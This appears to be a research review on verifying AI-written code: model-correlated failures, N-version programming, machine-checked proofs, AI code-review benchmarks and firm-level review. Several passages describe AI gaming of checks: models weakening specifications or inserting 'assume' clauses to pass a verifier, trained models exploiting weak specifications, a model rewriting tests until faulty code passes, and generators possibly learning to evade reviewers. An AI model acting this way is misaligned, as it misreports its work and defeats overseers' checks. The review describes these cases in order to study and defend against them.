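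Using a different model restores some independence. When Nogueira and colleagues combined three programs by majority vote, programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement expected if they failed independently, while programs from different models achieved 44%. Changing the instructions or the programming language made much less difference. But including weaker models can reduce accuracy. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, was right 97% of the time, while GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time. These figures are for programs that vote. A model that writes tests for another model's code might do better or worse.

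Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These correlations probably exaggerate the problem for code, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong at once.

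**Comparing implementations** removes the need for expected answers, because a developer can run two programs on the same inputs and investigate any differences in the results. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested this idea in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) by repeating the 1986 experiment with AI. They obtained 48 working versions of the missile program, written in three programming languages by several companies' models. At least two versions failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

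Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the first circle is far larger than the second. Versions in different languages and from different companies made this mistake, and many of them failed on the same inputs.

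Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Much of that drop is due to one version that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single versions would have been 173. When two of the three versions shared the geometry mistake, they outvoted the correct one, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

A larger group would have done much better. A vote of all 48 versions would have been right on every input, at least as judged by the reference program, because 27 of them never failed. Comparing all the versions would also have exposed every faulty result, because it would have differed from the results of those 27. Writing 48 versions of a small program is now affordable, but doing the same for a large system that changes every day would be much harder.

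Running a program shows what it does, but not what it should do. Charoosaei and colleagues let their model run its tests, and it revised them until they passed on the faulty code. The test results would have been more useful with something independent to compare them with, such as a bug report, an earlier version or a second implementation. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of running the code.

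All four remedies also depend on the task description. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a passage about angles that programmers could reasonably implement in two ways. If the shop's owner wrote "over $100" but meant "$100 or more", a fresh session would write the wrong test, a different model would approve it and every implementation would give the same wrong result.

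## Whether machine-checked proofs let checking scale with AI

A proof checker avoids mistakes that two AI models might share, because it doesn't rely on a second model's opinion. If AI can write formal proofs cheaply, the amount of work people can check should grow with their computing budget. The weak point is the specification, which the checker doesn't verify.

### From specification to verdict

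Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This is the shop's faulty discount function in Dafny:

```
method FinalPrice(total: real, member: bool) returns (price: real)
    requires total >= 0.0
    ensures member && total >= 100.0 ==> price == 0.9 * total
    ensures !(member && total >= 100.0) ==> price == total
{
    if member && total > 100.0 { price := 0.9 * total; }
    else { price := total; }
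}
```

The "requires" line gives the condition the function's input must meet, and the "ensures" lines give the conditions its result must meet. These three lines are the specification, and the part in braces is the code.

The verifier turns the code and the specification into *proof obligations*, statements that must be true if the code meets the specification. It passes them to a *solver*, a program that automatically checks whether logical formulas hold. The function has two paths. On one, the customer is a member and the total is above $100, so the price is 90% of the total, as required. On the other, the price equals the total. The solver has to show that no member with an order of $100 or more takes this second path. It can't, because a member with an order of exactly $100 does, so Dafny rejects the function. If the programmer changes ">" to ">=", Dafny accepts the function for every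 possible total without running it.

The solver needs more help with programs that contain loops. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that searches a list for a value. The loop can run any number of times, so the solver can't follow every path. The programmer has to supply a *loop invariant*, a fact that stays true on every pass, such as "the value is not among the items searched so far". The solver then checks that the fact holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. Finding these invariants is most of the work of proving a program correct, and it is the part AI can take over. In Lean and Rocq, two other proof languages, the author spells out more of the argument, and the proof checker is called the *kernel*.

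A model rewarded for getting its code accepted could cheat in two ways. It could add "requires total != 100.0" to the specification, which excludes the one kind of order that the faulty function gets wrong. Or it could put "assume total != 100.0" in the code, which makes the verifier treat that condition as true without proof. In both cases the verifier would accept the faulty function.

People who rely on a proof don't have to trust the model that wrote it, but they do need a sound checker, the right specification, and confirmation that the proof uses no extra assumptions.

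### How success rates have changed

DafnyBench contains 782 programs from which researchers removed the loop invariants and other proof steps. A model receives the code and the specification and has to restore the proof. In about a year, the best result for a single model rose from about 68% to about 89%. The often-quoted figure of 96%, from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), is the share of programs for which at least one of the tested models succeeded.

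*Vericoding* is a harder task, in which the model receives only a formal specification and writes both the code and the proof. Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts on most tasks and showed it the verifier's error messages between attempts. In 2025 the success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean.

Part of this difference comes from the languages, because Dafny and Verus use a solver for routine logic and Lean leaves more of it to the model. The tasks may also contribute. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks that passed quality checks, 4,006 came from a source that the other two languages lacked, and some of those required several functions that work together.

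These rates are now out of date, but later results use different tasks and aren't directly comparable. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) kept the model fixed and improved the system around it. The system split each Lean proof into smaller goals and used the checker's error messages to repair failed steps. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, this raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. Results remained weak on tasks from a real cryptography library, where proofs depend on a large body of existing code.

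In October 2026, Ma and colleagues trained open models of up to 35 billion parameters against a verifier. A pass or fail teaches a model little when nearly every attempt fails, so they rewarded each attempt for the share of proof obligations it met. They counted the obligations before the model began, so it couldn't raise its score by setting itself easier ones.

| Task | Before training | After training |
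|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench: write code and proof | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| SWE-Proof: write code and proof | 56.3% | 100% |
| SWE-Proof: also write a patch that passes the project's hidden tests | 59.6% | 72.5% |

On the DafnyBench task, a model trained with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0%. The trained models also improved on Verus programs, although their training included neither Verus nor Rust. This task is harder than the one behind the rise from 68% to 89%, because the model has to write the code as well as the proof.

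The last two rows of the table show why a proof may provide little evidence that the product works. SWE-Proof takes real issues from SWE-bench Verified and pairs each with a separate Python program that models the behavior the fix requires. The proof covers that model, not the project's own code, so an agent can prove the model correct and still submit a patch that fails the tests. Some of those patches may be correct, since OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions.

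Accounts from engineers also suggest that proofs now take much less work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, described the tool as surprisingly good at proofs but in need of an expert as project manager. Developers writing on category.xyz spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that any transaction their blockchain design accepts can pay its fees. They would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of that proof, though they have not tested this. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying a cryptographic protocol took only one to two times as long as writing the paper that describes it, and that the work exposed a real bug.

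### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced a project that applied AI-written proofs to ordinary software not designed for verification. Its 123 libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source code. A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to part of a library, called the entry point.

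Even a fast fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are about 10²⁴ ten-byte strings, and trying them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years. Fuzzing can therefore show only that no crash has been found so far. The project instead proved that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, failed assertion or *memory-safety error* (reading or writing memory that the program shouldn't touch). Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points, and the work took a few weeks.

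A program that can crash cannot be proved crash-free, so attempting the proof is also a way to search for bugs. The Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing, or testing with random inputs, had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. Since the libraries already had fuzz tests, this is direct evidence that attempting proofs catches bugs that random testing misses.

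OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, while Keles puts it at a billion. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. For comparison, people wrote 200,000 lines of proof for seL4, the verified operating-system core, or 23 per line of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). A line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, so Claude's proofs were much longer for the same amount of code. The extra length matters little for trust, because nobody has to read the proofs, but it uses more computing.

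Comparing a few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the progress, because the few weeks are calendar time and leave out the size of the team and the cost of the computing. The two projects also proved different things. The seL4 proof establishes that the system does what a detailed specification requires, while a no-crash theorem would hold even for the shop's faulty discount function and would not rule out many of the logic bugs that Anthropic studied later.

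The theorems also hold only in a simplified model of a computer. They cover programs compiled for RISC-V chips, although most servers and personal computers use other designs. In the model, each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and loads no outside code while running. A library could satisfy its theorem and still fail when two threads use it at once, or when an application calls a function that the fuzz test never reaches.

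The restriction to RISC-V may be temporary. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a machine-checked proof that covers a complete program on x86, the instruction set used in most personal computers. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. Human experts guided the AI. Like Anthropic and Theorem, Leip's team worked on the compiled program instead of its source code, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

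### Why mathematics is the favorable case

In mathematics the specification is the statement of the theorem, which is often settled long before an AI proves it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, already contained a formal version of this statement. When Claude finished its proof in August 2026, a comparison program confirmed that it had proved the same statement as Mathlib's. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that it contains no unproved placeholders. Together these checks rule out both ways of cheating, which are changing the statement and assuming the result.

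A proof checker can reject a flawed formal proof with almost no work from readers, and the history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work that can save. Anthropic recounts that a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and several mathematicians examined it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed another year to repair it.

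Mathematicians had expected the formalization to take years. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community effort to do it, for which he holds a five-year grant. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Humans guided the mathematics only by occasionally telling the agents which part to do next. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded once they used a platform that maintained a shared map of the theorems and their dependencies.

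Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem three decades earlier, so the achievement was entirely in checking. Buzzard said in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that people learn nothing new about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about formalization. He expects such tools to find errors in published work, reduce the load on referees and check mathematics that AI writes, which he calls an extremely laborious job for people today.

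Formalizing proofs is also becoming affordable for ordinary users. In a small experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions over three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Some theorems are harder to state than Fermat's. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze. A team of experts needed a month just to translate the statement of its key theorem into Lean. When a result relies on new definitions, experts must confirm that the formal definitions mean what mathematicians intend, because the checker would accept a valid proof about the wrong objects. Anthropic also does not think formal proofs should replace explanations people can follow.

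### Weak specifications

Software specifications are rarely as settled as Fermat's theorem, and both people and models write bad ones. To build their benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues had models translate specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean. Another model compared each translation with the original to catch any that had become trivial, such as "ensures true", which every program satisfies. When the researchers read a random sample, they still found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy, some because the AI translation had dropped a requirement and others because the human author had left out part of what the description asked for.

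Training makes such gaps more dangerous, because a model can learn to look for them. Tan trained models on Dafny tasks, and the rate of verified solutions rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work using the verifier's feedback. On the remaining tasks, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method both changed, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much the models cheated.

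This is reward hacking against a checker that made no mistakes. The Qwen Team's argument about tests and AI judges therefore also applies to proofs, except that the weak point is confined to the specification and the assumptions.

Ma and colleagues defended against tampering with an automatic audit. It compares the specification in the finished program with the original and rejects any change, and it looks for instructions that tell the verifier to assume something. The audit counts for more than the verifier's verdict:

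| What the model does | Score for the submission |
|---|---|
| Proves the program correct, with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Submits an honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Gets the program verified by changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Assumes something that it had to prove | −2 or lower |

A model that submits nothing scores −1.5, which is lower than any honest attempt but higher than a submission that assumes the answer. The audit would catch a model that added "requires total != 100.0" to the shop's specification, but not a shop owner's mistake in writing "more than $100" there.

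Somebody has to read the specification, which can be long. The median specification in DafnyBench has 16 lines. In SWE-Proof, which covers real software issues, the median is 117 lines, with four conditions on the input and eight on the result. Many bug fixes are shorter than that, so a reviewer might find it quicker to read the code.

Succinct's experience with Claude was more encouraging than Tan's. A mistake in the definitions and assumptions that people had to take on trust made one theorem weaker than the claim in the paper. Claude could have proved the weaker version, but internally it proved the stronger one. The engineers never caught it taking shortcuts. But this was one project, and Claude was not being trained against the checker, as Tan's models were when they learned to cheat. The engineers also found most of the project's problems only after building a custom tool to audit the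 theorem statements.

The label "formally verified" can therefore cover very different amounts of assurance. A review hosted by the Ethereum Foundation examined the claim that SP1, software that produces evidence that a program ran correctly, was formally verified. The announcement had listed standard assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel, and less usual ones, including that memory behaves consistently, that certain lookup tables are right and that the mechanism joining separately proved parts works. The reviewers cataloged what the code assumed and what it proved, working from the foundations up. This takes skilled human work, which is still needed when models get better at writing proofs.

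### Bugs that survived a proof

Verified programs can still fail in parts that their proofs don't cover. The 2026 post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a compression program verified in Lean. The central theorem was that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A Claude agent ran the program 105 million times on fuzzed inputs and found no memory errors in the code generated from it.

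It did find two bugs, both outside the boundary of the proofs. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which makes a program unusable. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. The theorem covers only files that the program itself compressed, so it guarantees nothing about damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. On balance the experiment supports formal verification, since the proved part held up under heavy attack. It also shows that once a proof exists, testers should look at what the proof doesn't cover.

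Proof software has bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove Fermat's theorem. They exploit a function that extracts part of a text. Given a request for one byte at an enormously high position, its logical definition returned an empty text, while its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

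The flaw was outside the kernel. The false proof used an option that lets Lean run compiled code and accept the result, which means people must trust the compiler too. Lean lists this as an extra axiom, so anyone who checked which axioms the proof used would have seen it. Claude's proof of the theorem relies only on the three standard axioms, so it could not have used this option.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, found the bug while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days. Better models can therefore help find bugs in proof checkers. The same ability could also help a misaligned system find such a bug and not report it, which is a reason to check important proofs with several independently written kernels.

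### Reusing what people have already written

One reply to the specification problem is that people have often written down what software should do, though not as a formal specification. The Anthropic and Theorem project took its requirements from existing fuzz tests, so Claude did not decide what counted as success and had less opportunity to make the theorem easy to prove. Fuzz tests can also check for more than crashes. If a test asserts that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, a proof that no assertion fails establishes that too.

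Published standards are another source. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows the published standard that defines the format. Engineers had agreed on that standard long before any model wrote a proof about it.

An existing program can serve as the reference when no standard exists. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the main Python interpreter, behaves. That description could have been wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases, according to OpenNET. Testing cannot prove the description right, but it provides evidence from outside the model.

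Andrews and Zhang (2026) took this approach further in *Formalizing CPython*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about it. A function counts as finished only after a second agent has reviewed the work. By November 2026 the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython.

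A copy of existing code reproduces its bugs, just as a test written from existing code does. Python has no precise written definition to compare the copy with, and in practice the language is whatever CPython does. Yet the project produced 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. To prove anything about a function, the agents had to state exactly what it does in every odd case, and some of those cases were plainly wrong once stated. This works better for faults that anyone would recognize than for less obvious ones, such as a discount that is off by a dollar.

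A formal description can also be worth the effort for reasons other than proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that even before anyone completes a proof, engineers can use the description as a reference for fuzzing, testing later versions and generating code.

Reuse helps most with old, widely used software, which has tests, standards and years of use. New software often has none of these. Keles observes that people used to ask how they could prove something about a program and now ask what there is to prove. For the online shop, no public standard defines the discount and no earlier program shows whether the $100 includes shipping, so somebody at the shop has to decide.

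## How good AI code reviewers have become

Most software has no formal specification, so developers rely on tests and code review. A reviewer can use any evidence of what a program should do, such as a help page, an old bug report or the way the rest of the code uses a function. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

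### From a code change to a comment

Most early AI reviewers saw little more than the changed lines. Current ones are often agents that can search the whole repository and run programs. Suppose a pull request adds a shop's discount function. The reviewer reads the change, searches the repository for other mentions of the discount, and finds a help page offering members 10% off orders of "$100 or more". The code seems to apply the discount only to orders over $100, so the reviewer runs the function on a member's $100 order. The function returns $100 instead of $90, and the reviewer posts a comment that includes this result.

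AI reviewers rarely run the code they review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models spent 75% of their turns reading and searching while reviewing, and only 8% running code. Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer of the ten, ran code a little more often, which exposed a few bugs that the other models missed. In one review, it installed a development kit and built a small test project to prove that a file was missing from the finished program.

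AI code reviewers usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. Six leading models opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of their reviews, commented on that file in 80.2% and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%. Some reviews failed because the model relied on the author's account of the code. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do. An AI that generates code usually writes the description too, so a confident but false description could mislead the reviewer.

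### When a comment is worth making

The reviewer also has to decide whether a suspicion is worth a developer's time. Written as a formula, the expected-value rule that Trębacz and colleagues use is:

value of a comment = p × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the chance that the comment is correct. Suppose a bug would cost the shop $500, checking the comment takes $25 of a developer's time, and a false alarm costs another $50 because developers start to ignore the tool. If the comment is 60% likely to be correct, its value is $300 − $25 − $20, or $255. If it is 10% likely to be correct, its value is $50 − $25 − $45, or −$20, and the reviewer should not post it.

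The break-even point in this example is about 14%. For a security hole that would cost $5,000, it falls to 1.5%. A comment about a misspelling in someone's personal notebook may not be worth making even if it is certain to be correct, because it saves almost nothing. Since the right threshold depends on the project, OpenAI lets teams adjust it with written instructions.

Checking can cost far more than $25. In a talk, Trębacz described a comment on some old code that looked wrong at first, and it took an hour's work to find out that it was right.

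Copilot posts nothing in 29% of its reviews, but under this rule, some of those changes may still contain bugs that seemed too unlikely to mention. The automatic checks OpenAI uses when training models to write code can raise more false alarms, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there. Those checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to infer what a developer wanted.

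### OpenAI's study of its own reviewer

OpenAI built CriticGPT (2024) for simpler tasks, and it wasn't suitable for everyday use. In the December 2025 study, experienced engineers judged AI comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Dedicated training in code review improved the results further. Developers can therefore improve a checker without waiting for a more capable underlying model.

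The study also reports that, in ordinary use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. If each Codex pull request that drew comments had received only one, about 17% of all Codex pull requests would have changed as a result.

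Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written and human-written code. The 7-point difference could mean that the reviewer is wrong more often about AI-written code, or that people are less willing to revise code they didn't write. Neither percentage covers the 64% of Codex pull requests that received no comment.

In a more controlled test, the researchers collected problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. They gave a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, different token budgets and counted how many of these problems it found. It found a large share of the serious problems even with small budgets, and larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms.

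The reviewer consistently found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code, and the difference grew as the budget shrank. This is a concern for teams that respond to many more AI-written changes by reducing the budget for each review.

### Bugs missing from the list

A test built from known problems can't measure how much a reviewer misses. Suppose a set of changes contains ten serious bugs, and people have confirmed the six that an earlier reviewer found. If a new reviewer finds five of those six and none of the other four, it scores 83%, although its true recall is 50%. If it also finds the other four, its true recall is 90%, but its score is still 83%. People would have to investigate the extra findings to tell the difference. The list of confirmed bugs is also likely to lack any that the generator and both reviewers overlook for the same reason.

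The researchers want to know whether judging code remains easier for their models than writing it, and whether the generator is learning to evade the reviewer. They say that no clean direct measurement of this exists. Instead they watch several proxies:

- how often the reviewer finds real problems in Codex's code compared with human-written code
- how often authors change their code after a comment (52.7% of the time inside OpenAI)
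- how developers react to comments (over 80% of reactions are positive)
- how often a merged change later needs a bug fix

The reviewer would comment on fewer of Codex's changes if Codex made fewer mistakes or if it learned to hide them from the reviewer, so a falling comment rate doesn't show which has happened. Later bug fixes are better evidence, because people can find those bugs without the reviewer's help. OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that need such fixes. The reviewer may be the reason, but better code generators would have the same effect, and some well-hidden faults may not have been found yet.

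### Successive models on the same bugs

The clearest public series comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark built by Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. It contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later fixed. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the rest came to light afterwards. A model succeeds if one of its five most important findings matches the known bug.

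| Model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that came to light later | Average | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% | 53.6% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 55.6% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 3.1 |

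The best score rose by 24 points between February and July 2026, but nearly all of the gain came from Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models improved by less than 4 points over three versions.

Part of Anthropic's gain came from reporting more findings. Claude Opus 5 lists almost three times as many as Opus 4.6. If only the top finding counts, the average rose from 36% to 42%. A prompt asking for a more comprehensive review raised Opus 4.8's score to 64% and left Opus 5's at about 71%, which cut the gap between them from 14 points to 7. Opus 4.8 could evidently have reported more bugs than it did by default.

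The benchmark doesn't measure precision, because each pull request has one known bug. The other findings in an Opus 5 review could be real bugs that nobody has recorded or false alarms.

Half of the bugs in CRBugBench had escaped human review, so it avoids one limit of OpenAI's test, though it still can't include bugs that nobody ever found. Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Together, the reviewers and Opus 5 would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs in the benchmark. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the models were better at spotting severe bugs.

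Scores fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from two very large private repositories, although newer models still did better than older ones. The private code cannot have been in the models' training data, but some of the open-source code may have been. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% of the open-source bugs, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop.

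### Why other benchmarks give lower scores

Other benchmarks from 2026 make AI reviewers look much weaker, largely because they count success differently. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned 234 comments by human reviewers into automatic tests. An AI tool reviewed each change, a separate coding agent revised the code according to the review, and the tests checked whether the revision addressed the human reviewer's concern. Four tools scored between 20% and 32%. Counting a test as passed if any of the four succeeded on it raises the figure to 41.5%.

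This measures agreement with people more than skill at finding bugs. About 82% of the tests inspect the text of the code instead of running it. In one case, a person and an AI tool both noticed that a database field was too short, but the tool failed because it suggested a higher limit and the person wanted no limit. Two researchers read a sample of 92 AI comments and judged 84% of them useful.

Human judgment is also a noisy standard. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%.

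*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified back to the pull requests that introduced them. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. The result dates from November 2026 but comes from older models such as GPT-5.2, so it doesn't show that reviewers got worse after July. GPT-5-mini, which both studies tested, found 34% of the bugs here and 44% on CRBugBench, so scores from different benchmarks can't be combined into a time series.

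Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs in that study, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A tool can make sensible suggestions that developers like and still miss important bugs, so the usefulness of its comments is a poor measure of the share of bugs it finds.

### What the vendors publish

The longest series of vendor figures comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and a reviewer called Bugbot. Cursor tracks the *resolution rate*, the share of reported bugs that developers fix before merging the change. An AI model judges whether each bug was fixed. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* reports that the rate rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78%. Cursor puts five rival products between 31% and 63%. Its figure for OpenAI's Codex, 45%, is close to OpenAI's own.

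*Building a better Bugbot* reports that as Bugbot's resolution rate rose from 52% to over 70%, the number of resolved bugs per pull request more than doubled. Bugbot must therefore have reported roughly 1.5 times as many bugs per pull request, so it probably did not raise its rate by reporting only the most obvious ones. Either it became better at finding bugs or the code it reviewed contained more of them. In June 2026, Cursor announced a further 10% increase in bugs found per review, at 22% lower cost (Smale, Volkov and Zhao, *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper*, 2026).

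Zhao treats every unresolved report as a false positive, although a developer may ignore a real bug. A developer may also let a coding agent act on every comment, right or wrong, which would raise the resolution rate even if the reviewer had not improved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that such rates need further validation before they count as evidence of real repair.

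*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that developers adopted a larger share of suggestions from human reviewers than from AI ones. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that 54% of the company's pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced its AI reviewer. This shows that more changes get a close look, but it doesn't show that the reviewer is improving. Anthropic also says engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true error rate is probably higher, since an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

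GitHub now publishes estimates of recall, which most vendors do not. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, gives figures for three versions of Copilot's reviewer:

| Version | AI reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3, plus 1 to check their findings | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
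| Max | 8, plus 1 to check their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Max costs about 42 times as much as Lite and catches 10 points more. GitHub tested it only on code from GitHub and Microsoft, so the comparison is rough.

GitHub also found that a combination of models from two companies caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best setup with a single model caught 61.3% for the same budget. Mixing models should help if their errors are less correlated. Yang and colleagues found no such benefit. Three reviews by the same model together caught 61% of the bugs, and three by different models caught 60%.

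Vendors' scores on their own benchmarks deserve particular caution. DeepSource, which sells its own code review tool, reports in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* that the review tool Greptile scored 82% in its maker's evaluation and 45% when another competitor tested it on the same five repositories.

### Reviewers against generators

The best reviewers have probably improved fast enough since early 2026 to offset growth in the volume of ordinary code changes. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 52.3% of the bugs on CRBugBench, and Opus 5, released five months later, missed 28.1%. The number of defective changes could therefore have grown to 1.9 times its earlier level without more bugs getting through. Anthropic says its engineers' code output tripled in a year, which at a steady rate means growing to about 1.6 times in five months. If a team's output grew that fast and the share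 of defective changes stayed the same, upgrading its reviewer from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 would have let fewer bugs through than before.

A team that switched its code reviewer from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen the share of defects missed fall from 46.4% to 42.7%, which would offset only a 9% increase in defective changes.

This calculation assumes that new bugs are as easy to catch as the old ones in the benchmark, whose pull requests date from 2015 to 2026. OpenAI's lower recall on Codex's code suggests that new bugs are harder to catch. On CRBugBench, the odds of catching a bug also fell by about 41% with each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. As generators take on longer tasks, their changes will probably get larger, and reviewers will miss more bugs unless people split the work into smaller pieces.

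A large improvement in producing work may also bring only a small improvement in reviewing it. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish week-long tasks. But *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports that the model caught only about 4% more of the known bugs when CodeRabbit, another vendor of AI reviews, tried it as a reviewer. That was an early test in a single product, and a system designed around the new model might gain more.

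## What has happened to review inside firms

Benchmarks measure how many bugs an AI reviewer can catch. Whether a firm's checking keeps up with production also depends on how often the firm uses that reviewer, who has to approve each change and how busy those people are. Across several hundred firms, pull requests took over 50% longer to get approved after the firms adopted coding agents, while the number of reported bugs stayed about level.

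### Before and after coding agents

These results come from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). The two Harvard economists used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records cover code changes, calendars, AI tool use and the tasks that teams track in a program called Jira, so the economists could follow work from the first lines of code to the finished feature.

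The researchers used *staggered difference-in-differences*, which compares firms that adopted coding agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between February and August, pull requests rise by 40% at the March firm and by 15% at the September firm, which still has no agents. The 15% is used as an estimate of the growth the March firm would have had without agents, so the estimated effect of agents is 25 percentage points. The real analysis pools many such comparisons.

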